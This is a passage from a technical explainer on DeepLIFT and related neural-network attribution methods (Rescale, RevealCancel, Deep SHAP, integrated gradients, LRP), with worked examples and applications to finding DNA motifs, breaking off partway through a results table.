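The Linear rule applies to the weighted sums. If $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the bias $b$ is the same in both runs and cancels, leaving $\Delta y = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$. Each input contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$, and its multiplier is the weight $w_i$. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, note that this cancellation makes the decomposition exact. In LRP, the older method that redistributes the output itself, the bias terms can absorb some of the credit.

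The Rescale rule applies to functions of one input, such as ReLU. That input has to receive the whole difference, so the multiplier is

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

On a graph of the function, the gradient is the slope of the curve at the actual input, and the multiplier is the slope of a straight line from the reference point to the actual point. When the two points are very close, dividing by the small difference between their inputs is numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead.

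The difference between the two slopes matters most when the function has flattened out. One example is the network $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ with both inputs equal to 1 and both references equal to 0. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, this network computes the OR function from earlier.

| Quantity | Reference | Actual | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $i_1$ and $i_2$ (each) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
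| $u = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient of $y$ with respect to either input is zero, because $u$ is below zero, where the ReLU is flat. DeepLIFT multiplies −1 (from input to $u$), $-1/-2 = 0.5$ (from $u$ to $h$) and −1 (from $h$ to $y$), which gives 0.5. Each input therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the difference of 1 in $y$.

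Gradient × input also has trouble at thresholds, where its score can jump even though the output barely changes. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, with a reference of $x = 0$. At $x = 9.9$, the output and gradient × input are both 0. At $x = 10.1$, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is now 1, so gradient × input gives $x$ a score of 10.1. The missing −10 goes to the bias, so a reader who looks only at the feature scores won't see it. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier is $0.1/10.1$ and the score is 0.1, which equals the change in output from the reference. DeepLIFT's score therefore rises gradually from zero as $x$ passes 10.

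### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule can still go wrong when positive and negative contributions meet inside a neuron. The example that Shrikumar and colleagues use is the smaller of two numbers, which a network can compute as

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$$

Let $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 2$, with zeros as the reference. The ReLU receives $3 - 2 = 1$ and outputs 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, $i_1$ contributes 3 and $i_2$ contributes −2. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from $i_1$, so $i_1$ gets $3 - 3 = 0$ and $i_2$, the smaller input, gets all the credit, $0 - (-2) = 2$. If the two values are swapped, $i_1$ gets all the credit. Gradient × input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the reference to the input, give the same result.

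That answer would be fine for a question about sensitivity, since a small change to the larger input has no effect on the minimum. But DeepLIFT is supposed to explain the rise from 0 to 2, which needed both inputs, because raising $i_2$ alone would have left the minimum at 0.

RevealCancel deals with this by splitting every difference into a positive part $\Delta x^+$ and a negative part $\Delta x^-$. In a weighted sum, the terms $w_i \Delta x_i$ that are above zero make up $\Delta y^+$ and those below zero make up $\Delta y^-$. (An input whose own positive and negative parts cancel exactly would pass nothing on, so it gets a multiplier of $0.5\,w_i$ towards each side.) For a non-linear function $f$, RevealCancel then asks what each part does, both on its own and after the other one:

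$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\bigr]$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\bigr]$$

The multipliers are $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$. Within a single neuron, $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$ are the Shapley values of a two-player game whose players are the positive and negative parts of $\Delta x$.

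For the minimum of 3 and 2, the positive part is 3, the negative part is −2 and $x^0 = 0$. So

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 2, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 3) = -1$$

After the subtraction, $i_1$ gets a credit of $3 - 2 = 1$ and $i_2$ gets $0 + 1 = 1$, so each input gets half of the minimum.

Because of this extra sensitivity, RevealCancel can assign credit for an activation that never occurred. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 5)$ and receives a positive part of 6 and a negative part of −4. The total is 2, which is below the threshold, so the output is 0, the same as on the reference. Rescale gives both parts a score of zero. RevealCancel also considers the positive part alone, which would have exceeded the threshold by 1, and assigns scores of +0.5 to the positive part and −0.5 to the negative part. These scores are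 spurious if inputs below the threshold are only noise.

Some operations need their own rules. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which describes an earlier version of DeepLIFT, splits the joint effect of two multiplied neurons equally between them. In a layer that takes the maximum of its inputs, it gives all the credit to the largest input. The 2017 paper still lists maximum layers as an open question, along with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

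### Choosing the reference and the output

An analyst chooses only the reference input, and running the network on it gives the reference activations of all the other neurons. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing this input by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and sometimes comparing several references.

For images of white digits on black, the DeepLIFT paper uses an all-black image as the reference, because black is the background. Choosing a reference for DNA is harder because no letter represents an empty position. Networks usually read DNA as four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. One possible reference replaces these numbers with the letters' expected frequencies, such as 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Another option is to shuffle the sequence, which keeps the mix of letters but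 breaks up most patterns, then compute the scores against several shuffled copies and average them.

A third option is to put a zero in all four places, which doesn't correspond to any real DNA. The 2016 version adjusted the first layer to give this reference a meaning. Exactly one letter is present at each position, so subtracting the average of the four weights from each of them and adding that average to the bias leaves the network's output on real DNA unchanged. After that adjustment, an all-zero position has the same effect on the first layer as the average over the four letters. Without it, two networks that compute the same function on real sequences could get different scores.

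Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, also used an all-zeros reference, but for a practical reason. Its scores correlated better than those from the other references they considered with in-silico mutagenesis, which substitutes letters one at a time and records how the network's prediction changes. Choosing a reference this way is reasonable, but agreement with mutagenesis can then no longer serve as independent evidence for the scores.

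The analyst also has to decide which output to explain. A classifier normally ends with a sigmoid or softmax function, which converts its raw scores (logits) into probabilities. Suppose the logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and both inputs are zero in the reference, so the reference probability is 0.5. If $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is almost exactly 1 and $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each input gets 0.25. The contribution of $x_1$ has halved even though it adds just as much to the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute contributions to the logit, where $x_1$ gets 100 in both cases.

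In a softmax classifier with several classes, a pixel that adds 3 to every class's logit has no effect on the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. DeepLIFT removes such effects by subtracting a feature's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. The resulting scores are in units of logits and don't add up to a change in probability.

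### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, as in Lundberg and Lee's digit experiment, but used about 1,000 test images per conversion instead of 20. To turn an 8 into a 3, they scored every pixel for both classes and subtracted its "3" score from its "8" score. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved from 8 towards 3.

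DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other methods that use a backward pass. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that throws away negative signals at each ReLU, did poorly. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in some layers made DeepLIFT worse.

This seems to be good evidence for RevealCancel but not for the rest of the method. Integrated gradients also handles saturation and thresholds, but it did about as well as plain gradient × input, and Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that those two problems are probably uncommon on MNIST. So RevealCancel's advantage most likely came from how it treats positive and negative contributions. The test also suits DeepLIFT, because erasing a pixel makes it black, and black was the reference.

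The second experiment used simulated DNA, where the right answer is known. GATA1 and TAL1 are transcription factors, proteins that help switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of one or both motifs. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence had both motifs, whether it had GATA1, and whether it had TAL1.

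For each test sequence, "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" took the five best matches to each motif and added up the importance scores of the letters in each match. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores on the TAL1 task and low scores on the GATA1 task, and stronger matches should get higher scores. On the task that needs both motifs, matches to either motif should get high scores, and higher still when both motifs are present.

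- Guided Backprop (multiplied by the input's difference from the reference) gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task, and its scores on the joint task were no higher when both motifs were present.
- Gradient × input and Guided Backprop both jumped suddenly once a match reached a certain strength, then barely distinguished stronger matches from weaker ones. In one sequence, this gave a high score to CAGTTG, which had turned up by chance and resembles the TAL1 pattern CAGATG. It is the threshold problem from above in a trained network.
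- Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale throughout sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less on the joint task. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did.

The joint task resembles the minimum function because it requires both motifs, so the last result is roughly what we would expect from the worked example.

But using RevealCancel throughout the network gave noisy scores. The cleanest scores came from using Rescale in the two convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, which combines their outputs. Shrikumar and colleagues think that the convolutional neurons act as motif detectors. When a detector doesn't activate, any resemblance between its input and the motif is probably due to chance, but RevealCancel may still pass credit through it, as in the example with the threshold of 5. Combining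 the rules didn't help on MNIST, so the best choice of rules depends on the network and the data.

Planted motifs make this a stronger test than asking whether a heatmap looks plausible. But they are what the network should have used, and it did use them only if it learned the task well. The 2016 version used a similar but simpler simulation that required both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. Its network reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing), and most of its errors came from sequences where one of the patterns had appeared by chance. In this simulation, DeepLIFT found both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA.

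### Finding motifs in real DNA

DeepLIFT has had perhaps its clearest practical success in genomics. Avsec and colleagues built BPNet, a network that takes 1,000 letters of mouse DNA and predicts, letter by letter, where the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 bind in embryonic stem cells. It has 2,000 outputs for each protein, one per position on each of the two DNA strands. Explaining every output separately would take 2,000 backward passes per protein, so the team applied DeepLIFT to a weighted sum of the outputs that gives more weight to positions with more predicted binding.

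This gives a score for every letter of one sequence. To find general patterns, a program called TF-MoDISco collects the high-scoring stretches from thousands of sequences, aligns them, groups similar ones, and averages their scores. Avsec and colleagues found 51 patterns this way. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. Because the copies are nearly identical, counting letters makes the entire stretch look like a motif, whereas the averaged DeepLIFT scores picked out only the short parts that predicted binding. From the other 33 patterns, the team chose 11 representative motifs and located 241,005 instances of them in about 148,000 regions.

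Laboratory experiments have since supported some of these motifs. Avsec and colleagues used CRISPR gene editing to change two letters in a Sox2 motif and, in separate cells, two letters in a nearby Nanog motif, with three independently grown cell lines for each edit. Changing the Sox2 motif abolished Sox2 binding at that site and weakened Nanog binding across the region. Changing the Nanog motif abolished Nanog binding at that site and weakened it nearby, but had no noticeable effect on Sox2 binding. BPNet had predicted this one-way dependence. The analysis also found motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, two proteins whose binding was not in the training data, and further binding experiments confirmed both.

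Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, looked for weak motifs, which differ from the textbook pattern in several letters and are hard to find by searching for that pattern. They trained one network on protein binding and another on accessibility, meaning how open the DNA is to proteins. They computed the letter scores with Deep SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that averages over several references. Binding experiments, which were not used to train the accessibility network, showed the expected proteins at the motifs found this way. Ordinary pattern matching did much worse. Even among its 5,000 best matches for the joint Oct4-Sox2 motif, those that the network-based method had not also picked showed almost no specific binding.

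Weilert and colleagues then changed two letters of DNA at the site that Avsec and colleagues had edited. The letters were in a weak Oct4-Sox2 motif with five mismatches to the usual pattern, and accessibility fell significantly. At another site, two Sox2 motifs had the same letters but different neighbours. Disrupting the one close to other motifs cut accessibility more than threefold, while disrupting the more distant one had a slight effect. The network had correctly predicted the order of the effects, though their measured sizes differed slightly from its predictions.

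These edits show that the letters matter in living cells and that the networks had learned something real about gene regulation. They test DeepLIFT less directly, because its scores helped to find the sites, but the predictions that the experiments confirmed came from running the network on altered sequences. We also can't determine from an edit that abolishes binding whether a motif's score should have been 2 or 4.

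Scores can also be faithful to a network that has learned the wrong thing. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) trained a larger relative of BPNet on data from ATAC-seq, an experiment in which the enzyme Tn5 cuts accessible stretches of DNA. In the DeepLIFT scores for the predicted pattern of cuts, many of the motifs matched no known protein and instead resembled the sequences that Tn5 prefers to cut. The scores for the total number of cuts didn't have this problem. Prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed the mistake, because the enzyme's preferences help predict the data.

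Pampari and colleagues corrected for Tn5's sequence bias by training a small network on background DNA, where that bias dominates, and freezing its weights. They then trained the main network to predict what the small one could not. The enzyme's motifs disappeared from the main network's scores, leaving 41 to 60 distinct motifs in each of five human cell lines.

They also examined a single-letter mutation in a patient with a severe, undiagnosed neurodevelopmental disorder. ChromBPNet predicted that the mutation would reduce accessibility by 40% in a type of fetal brain cell. The letter scores suggest this is because it creates a binding site for NR2F1, a protein that represses genes. In mouse embryos, the mutated DNA no longer switched on a test gene in the forebrain, hindbrain and eyes, and switched it on more weakly in the midbrain. A second mutation nearby had no effect, as the network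 had predicted. The experiment confirms that the first mutation has an effect, but not that NR2F1 is the reason.

The evidence on individual scores is more mixed. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* compared DeepLIFT with a separate statistical method for scoring DNA letters, using the same experiment on the activity of short DNA fragments. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.43 over about 328,000 motif matches. At least one method flagged 51,730 of the matches as significant, and both flagged 10,556 of those, about four times as many as expected by chance. Neither set of scores is known to be correct, so the correlation doesn't show which method is at fault.

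Researchers still use DeepLIFT to find binding motifs. The 2026 release of JASPAR, a widely used motif database, has a new collection built with BPNet, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. According to *JASPAR 2026*, the collection covers 240 human transcription factors with 353 patterns, after quality checks against binding evidence from outside living cells. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* applies the same three tools to five proteins, including Tead and Yap1, and uses the resulting motif map to choose DNA for activity measurements.

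Researchers also use the scores to design simulated experiments. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, which draws on ChromBPNet models of 189 cell types, uses DeepLIFT to delete a motif without accidentally creating another. It estimates what each of the four DNA letters would contribute at every position of the motif, then inserts the letter with the score closest to zero.

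*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) presents PISA, which maps how each DNA letter affects the predicted signal at the positions around it. A single score per letter cannot show where along the DNA the letter has its effect.

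## Are DeepLIFT's scores Shapley values?

DeepLIFT's scores are Shapley values for a linear network, but they only approximate Shapley values for most other networks. For example, suppose a single neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and zeros as the reference, so the output rises from 0 to 3. The weighted sum rises by 4, so the Rescale multiplier is ¾ and the scores are 0.75 and 2.25. Shapley values also depend on the output with only one input present, which is 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added gives $x_1$ a score of $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$ and $x_2$ a score of $(2 + 3)/2 = 2.5$. The Shapley value gives $x_2$ more because $x_2$ can raise the output alone, while the Rescale rule divides the output in proportion to what each input added to the sum.

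Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, describe DeepLIFT's two rules as partial Shapley calculations. Rescale treats all the inputs to a neuron as one player, while RevealCancel treats the positive and negative parts as two. Both rules divide each player's credit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Using more players would bring the scores closer to the Shapley values, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of players. In the neuron above, both contributions are positive, so RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale.

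### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP in 2017 to bring DeepLIFT closer to the Shapley values. It keeps the backward pass and the chain rule, but defines each multiplier by a Shapley value. For a component $h$ of the network with inputs $y_j$,

$$m_j = \frac{\phi_j(h, y)}{y_j - E[y_j]}$$

The chain rule combines these into a multiplier $m_i$ for each input feature, and the feature's score is approximately $m_i(x_i - E[x_i])$.

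This is fast because the Shapley values of a weighted sum, a function of one input and a maximum are all easy to compute exactly. For the first two, they are the scores that DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules already give, so Deep SHAP's multipliers differ from DeepLIFT's only at maximum layers. Shrikumar and colleagues had left open how to handle those layers. Deep SHAP sorts the inputs to compute the Shapley values of a maximum of $M$ inputs in about $M^2$ steps instead of $M2^M$.

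The other change was to the reference, which in the 2017 version was a single input, the average of the background data. Chen and colleagues consider this a mistake for non-linear models. Take a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, an input of 12, and two background inputs, 0 and 20. The average background input is 10, where the output is 0, so the input gets a score of $2 - 0 = +2$. The neuron's outputs on the two background inputs are 0 and 10, so scoring the input against each of them gives +2 and −8, which average to −3. Marginal SHAP also gives −3, because it measures from the average output, 5, rather than from the output at the average input, 0.

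The corrected version runs DeepLIFT once for each background input $x^b$ in the background data $D$ and averages the scores:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x^b \in D} \phi_i(x, x^b)$$

Averaging DeepLIFT's scores over the background inputs adds no error. Marginal SHAP's value function is an average over those inputs, and the Shapley value is linear, so averaging the Shapley values for each input gives the same result as computing them from the averaged value function. Any error comes from DeepLIFT's scores against each single reference.

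Using several references also lets DeepLIFT credit pixels that a single reference would rule out. If the reference is an all-black image, a black pixel matches it, so DeepLIFT must give that pixel a score of zero however much the network relies on it. Chen and colleagues explained a classifier's predictions for photographs of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich. The dark pixels got little credit with a black reference and a lot with 1,000 random training images as references.

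Chen and colleagues prove that the chained scores are exact when every component is linear, because the multipliers reduce to the product of the weight matrices. The scores are also exact when every non-linear function depends on only one feature, because there is no joint effect to divide. When a non-linear function depends on several features, as in the neuron at the start, the scores are generally approximate.

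### Chains of separate models

The chain rule doesn't require the components to be layers of one network. Chen and colleagues use it to explain a series of models in which the output of one is an input to the next, and call the method G-DeepSHAP. If the first models produce intermediate outputs $s_j$ and a final model $h$ uses them, feature $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_j \phi_i(s_j)\,\frac{\phi_j(h)}{s_j(x) - s_j(x^b)}$$

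Suppose an applicant's credit score is 30 points below the reference applicant's, and this difference contributes 0.06 to the risk predicted by a bank's model. If missed payments account for 20 of those 30 points, their contribution to the predicted risk is $0.06 \times 20/30 = 0.04$. The bank's model and the credit-score model can use different attribution methods, such as TreeSHAP for trees and DeepLIFT for neural networks, provided that each method's scores satisfy completeness.

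In this arrangement, companies can explain a joint decision without showing each other their models. Chen and colleagues simulated it with home-equity loan data, feeding the outputs of a fraud model and a credit model into a bank's model. Explaining the bank's model alone would tell applicants only that their fraud and credit scores mattered. Chaining the explanations traced the credit score largely to the time since the last missed payment, and the fraud score to the age of the oldest account. Replacing the five features ranked highest by this method, out of 22, changed the predictions about as much as replacing the five ranked highest by the best sampling methods. Those methods need access to all three models and took several orders of magnitude longer.

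The last link can also be the model's error. Chen and colleagues explained the error of a model that uses health survey data to predict deaths. They converted body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data to imitate a recording mistake. Among people who had died, the attributions showed that weight was causing misclassifications. The attributions did not reveal the problem among survivors, because a higher weight made the model more confident, correctly, that they would live.

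### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raise a more basic objection to DeepLIFT. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can reach different weights that compute exactly the same function. They argue that an attribution method should then return the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it, and so does any Shapley method that uses only the model's outputs. DeepLIFT does not, as two small networks show:

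$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

When $x_1$ is at least 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$. When $x_1$ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives a number that is zero or negative in both networks, so both return 0. The functions are therefore identical. The Rescale rule works as follows at $(3, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the reference:

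| | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron fed by $x_1$ | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| Neuron fed by $x_2$ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Input to the outer ReLU | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Output | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Multiplier of the outer ReLU | ½ | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Score of $x_2$ | −1 × ½ = −0.5 | −1 × 1 = −1 |

The exact Shapley values depend only on the function's outputs, which are 2 at $(3, 0)$, 0 at $(0, 1)$ and 1 at $(3, 1)$. So $x_1$ gets $(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$ and $x_2$ gets $(0 - 1)/2 = -0.5$ in both networks. Rescale happens to give these values for $f$ but not for $g$. Deep SHAP with $(0, 0)$ as its only background input has the same error for $g$, since neither network has a maximum layer.

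Each step in the calculation for $g$ gives exact Shapley values for its own component. The change in the sum splits into 2 and −1, and the outer ReLU passes on the whole change with a multiplier of 1. But that multiplier describes only the combined change from 0 to 1. Changing $x_2$ alone would move the sum from 0 to −1 and leave the output at 0, so $x_2$ lowers the output in only one of the two orders in which the inputs can change, and the chained calculation loses this information.

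Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule does not hold for the finite differences that DeepLIFT uses in place of derivatives. The inequality they give as evidence is actually an equality, because the intermediate differences cancel. The chain rule for differences holds when each step has one variable, and problems arise only when a neuron combines several variables.

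RevealCancel gets both networks right because the outer neuron in each has exactly one positive and one negative contribution. But it isn't implementation invariant in general. In the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + x_2 - 1)$, replacing the inner neuron with two copies of itself whose outgoing weights are 2 and −1 leaves the function the same, but changes the RevealCancel scores at $(1, 3)$ from 0.75 and 2.25 to 0.9 and 2.1.

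One reply is that a method may legitimately describe the network as well as the function. The two networks perform different computations. The outer neuron in $g$ receives +2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, while the one in $f$ receives +3 and −1 and starts below its threshold. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom on the grounds that scores could otherwise carry information about the architecture, but that information can be useful, for example to someone debugging a network.

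This reply is more convincing for the scores of hidden neurons than for those of the input features. A reader who sees only that $x_2$ scored −1 can't tell how much of that comes from the function and how much from the wiring. An applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan has no interest in the wiring. Engineers also rearrange networks for reasons unrelated to the decision. For example, they often merge a batch normalisation layer, which rescales activations, into the layer before it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers do this to make explanations more consistent, which suggests that they regard differences due to wiring as artefacts.

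Chen and colleagues accept that G-DeepSHAP doesn't guarantee implementation invariance. They recommend the method for debugging and finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest exact methods or interpretable models where feasible.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to keep completeness without depending on the implementation. The method moves in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

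$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the example above, the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$ passes through the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, where both networks return $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The gradient is zero for the first half of the line and $(1, -1)$ for the second half. The scores are therefore $3 \times ½ = 1.5$ and $-1 \times ½ = -0.5$ for both networks, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports.

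Integrated gradients gives the Shapley values here, but the two methods differ. The Shapley value adds features one at a time, while integrated gradients moves them all together. In economics, the same calculation is a cost-sharing method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. It is like a game in which each player arrives in many tiny pieces, at the same rate as every other player.

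The Shapley value and integrated gradients give different scores for the function $x_1^2 x_2$ when both inputs equal 1 and the reference is all zeros. The output is zero if either input is zero, so the Shapley value gives each input ½. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of ⅔ and $x_2$ a score of ⅓, because the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ along the straight line from the reference to the input. The methods differ more when the function returns the smaller of two numbers. Integrated gradients then gives all the credit to the smaller number, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers "seems somewhat subjective".

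"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also proves that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to features with equal roles and equal values. This doesn't rule out the Shapley value, which meets the same conditions by averaging over many paths, one for each order of adding the features. The stronger argument for integrated gradients is that it takes less computation. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations to come within 5% of completeness, although a translation model needed up to 1,000.

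DeepLIFT needs even less computation. Ancona and colleagues describe its Rescale rule as a one-step approximation of integrated gradients, because it replaces the gradient of each non-linear function with its average between the reference and the input. They found the approximation good in most of their tests, especially on simple models, but it failed in recurrent networks that multiply activations. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(3, 1)$ the factors are 2 and 1, so the output is 2, but if the backward pass uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, each input gets a score of 2 and the total is 4. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT avoids this double counting by splitting a product equally between its factors.

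### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides up the output itself, so it assigns the output neuron a relevance equal to its value. Each neuron $j$ then passes its relevance $r_j$ back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Under the common ε-rule, input $i$ receives

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} w_{ji'}\,x_{i'} + b_j$$

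where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that this equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces the derivative of each activation function $\sigma$. For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 above zero and 0 below it, just like the derivative. So in a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, ε-LRP is the same as gradient × input. It is also the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference of zero if the network has no biases and every activation function passes through zero, as ReLU and tanh do.

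So in a ReLU network without biases, all three methods agree. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero also gives the same scores, because the gradient of such a network stays constant along a straight line from zero. This explains why all four methods agree on $\min(3, 2)$, and it means their agreement there is not independent evidence that the scores are right.

The ε-rule works poorly for the sigmoid function because the sigmoid isn't zero at $z = 0$. At $z = 0.01$ the sigmoid is about 0.50, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, whereas the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and suspect that these large ratios concentrate the credit on a few features.

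Whether LRP is implementation invariant depends on how it treats biases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports the same scores for LRP as for DeepLIFT, 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, and 2 and −1 for $g$. Leaving the bias out of $z_j$ gives these scores. With the bias included, as in the formula above, both networks get 3 and −1. These scores pass the invariance test but fail completeness, since they add up to 2 and the output is 1.

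### Adapting the rules to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, contain operations that the original rules don't cover. An attention layer computes three sets of numbers, called queries, keys and values, for the words in a text. It multiplies queries by keys, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses these weights to average the values. A propagation method therefore needs rules for multiplying queries by keys, for the softmax, and for multiplying weights by values.

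*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to a transformer to measure the importance of its attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer). It stopped the backward pass at the heads instead of continuing to the input words. In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed a method that later papers call CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also skipped the blocks between the attention layers.

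AttnLRP (Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It splits relevance equally between the two factors of a multiplication and replaces the softmax with a linear approximation around its current input. Like ε-LRP, it can run as a gradient calculation with altered derivatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it in this form to score the inputs of a forecasting model in one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies propagation rules to each operation in the computation graph that deep learning software records, so LRP doesn't need a separate version for each architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers has lacked positional attribution.

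You et al. show that the scores from AttnLRP's rule for multiplication depend on the implementation. The rule splits a product's score equally between its two factors. Let $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so $y = 24$. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, then $x_3$ gets 12 and the other inputs get 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets the 12. With zeros as the reference, the Shapley value is 8 for each input. The equal split is correct for a single product of two numbers. As with DeepLIFT, the error appears when one such step follows another.

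To test this on real data, You et al. trained a small attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits, then ran it with the multiplications grouped in two ways. The outputs were identical, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.79 for AttnLRP, compared with 1 for integrated gradients.

They then explained the predictions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, on two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB. The first measure was the average correlation with leave-one-out scores, which give the change in output when one word is missing. The second was a deletion test, which compares the model's output when removing the lowest-scoring words first and when removing the highest-scoring words first, with a larger gap being better.

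| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
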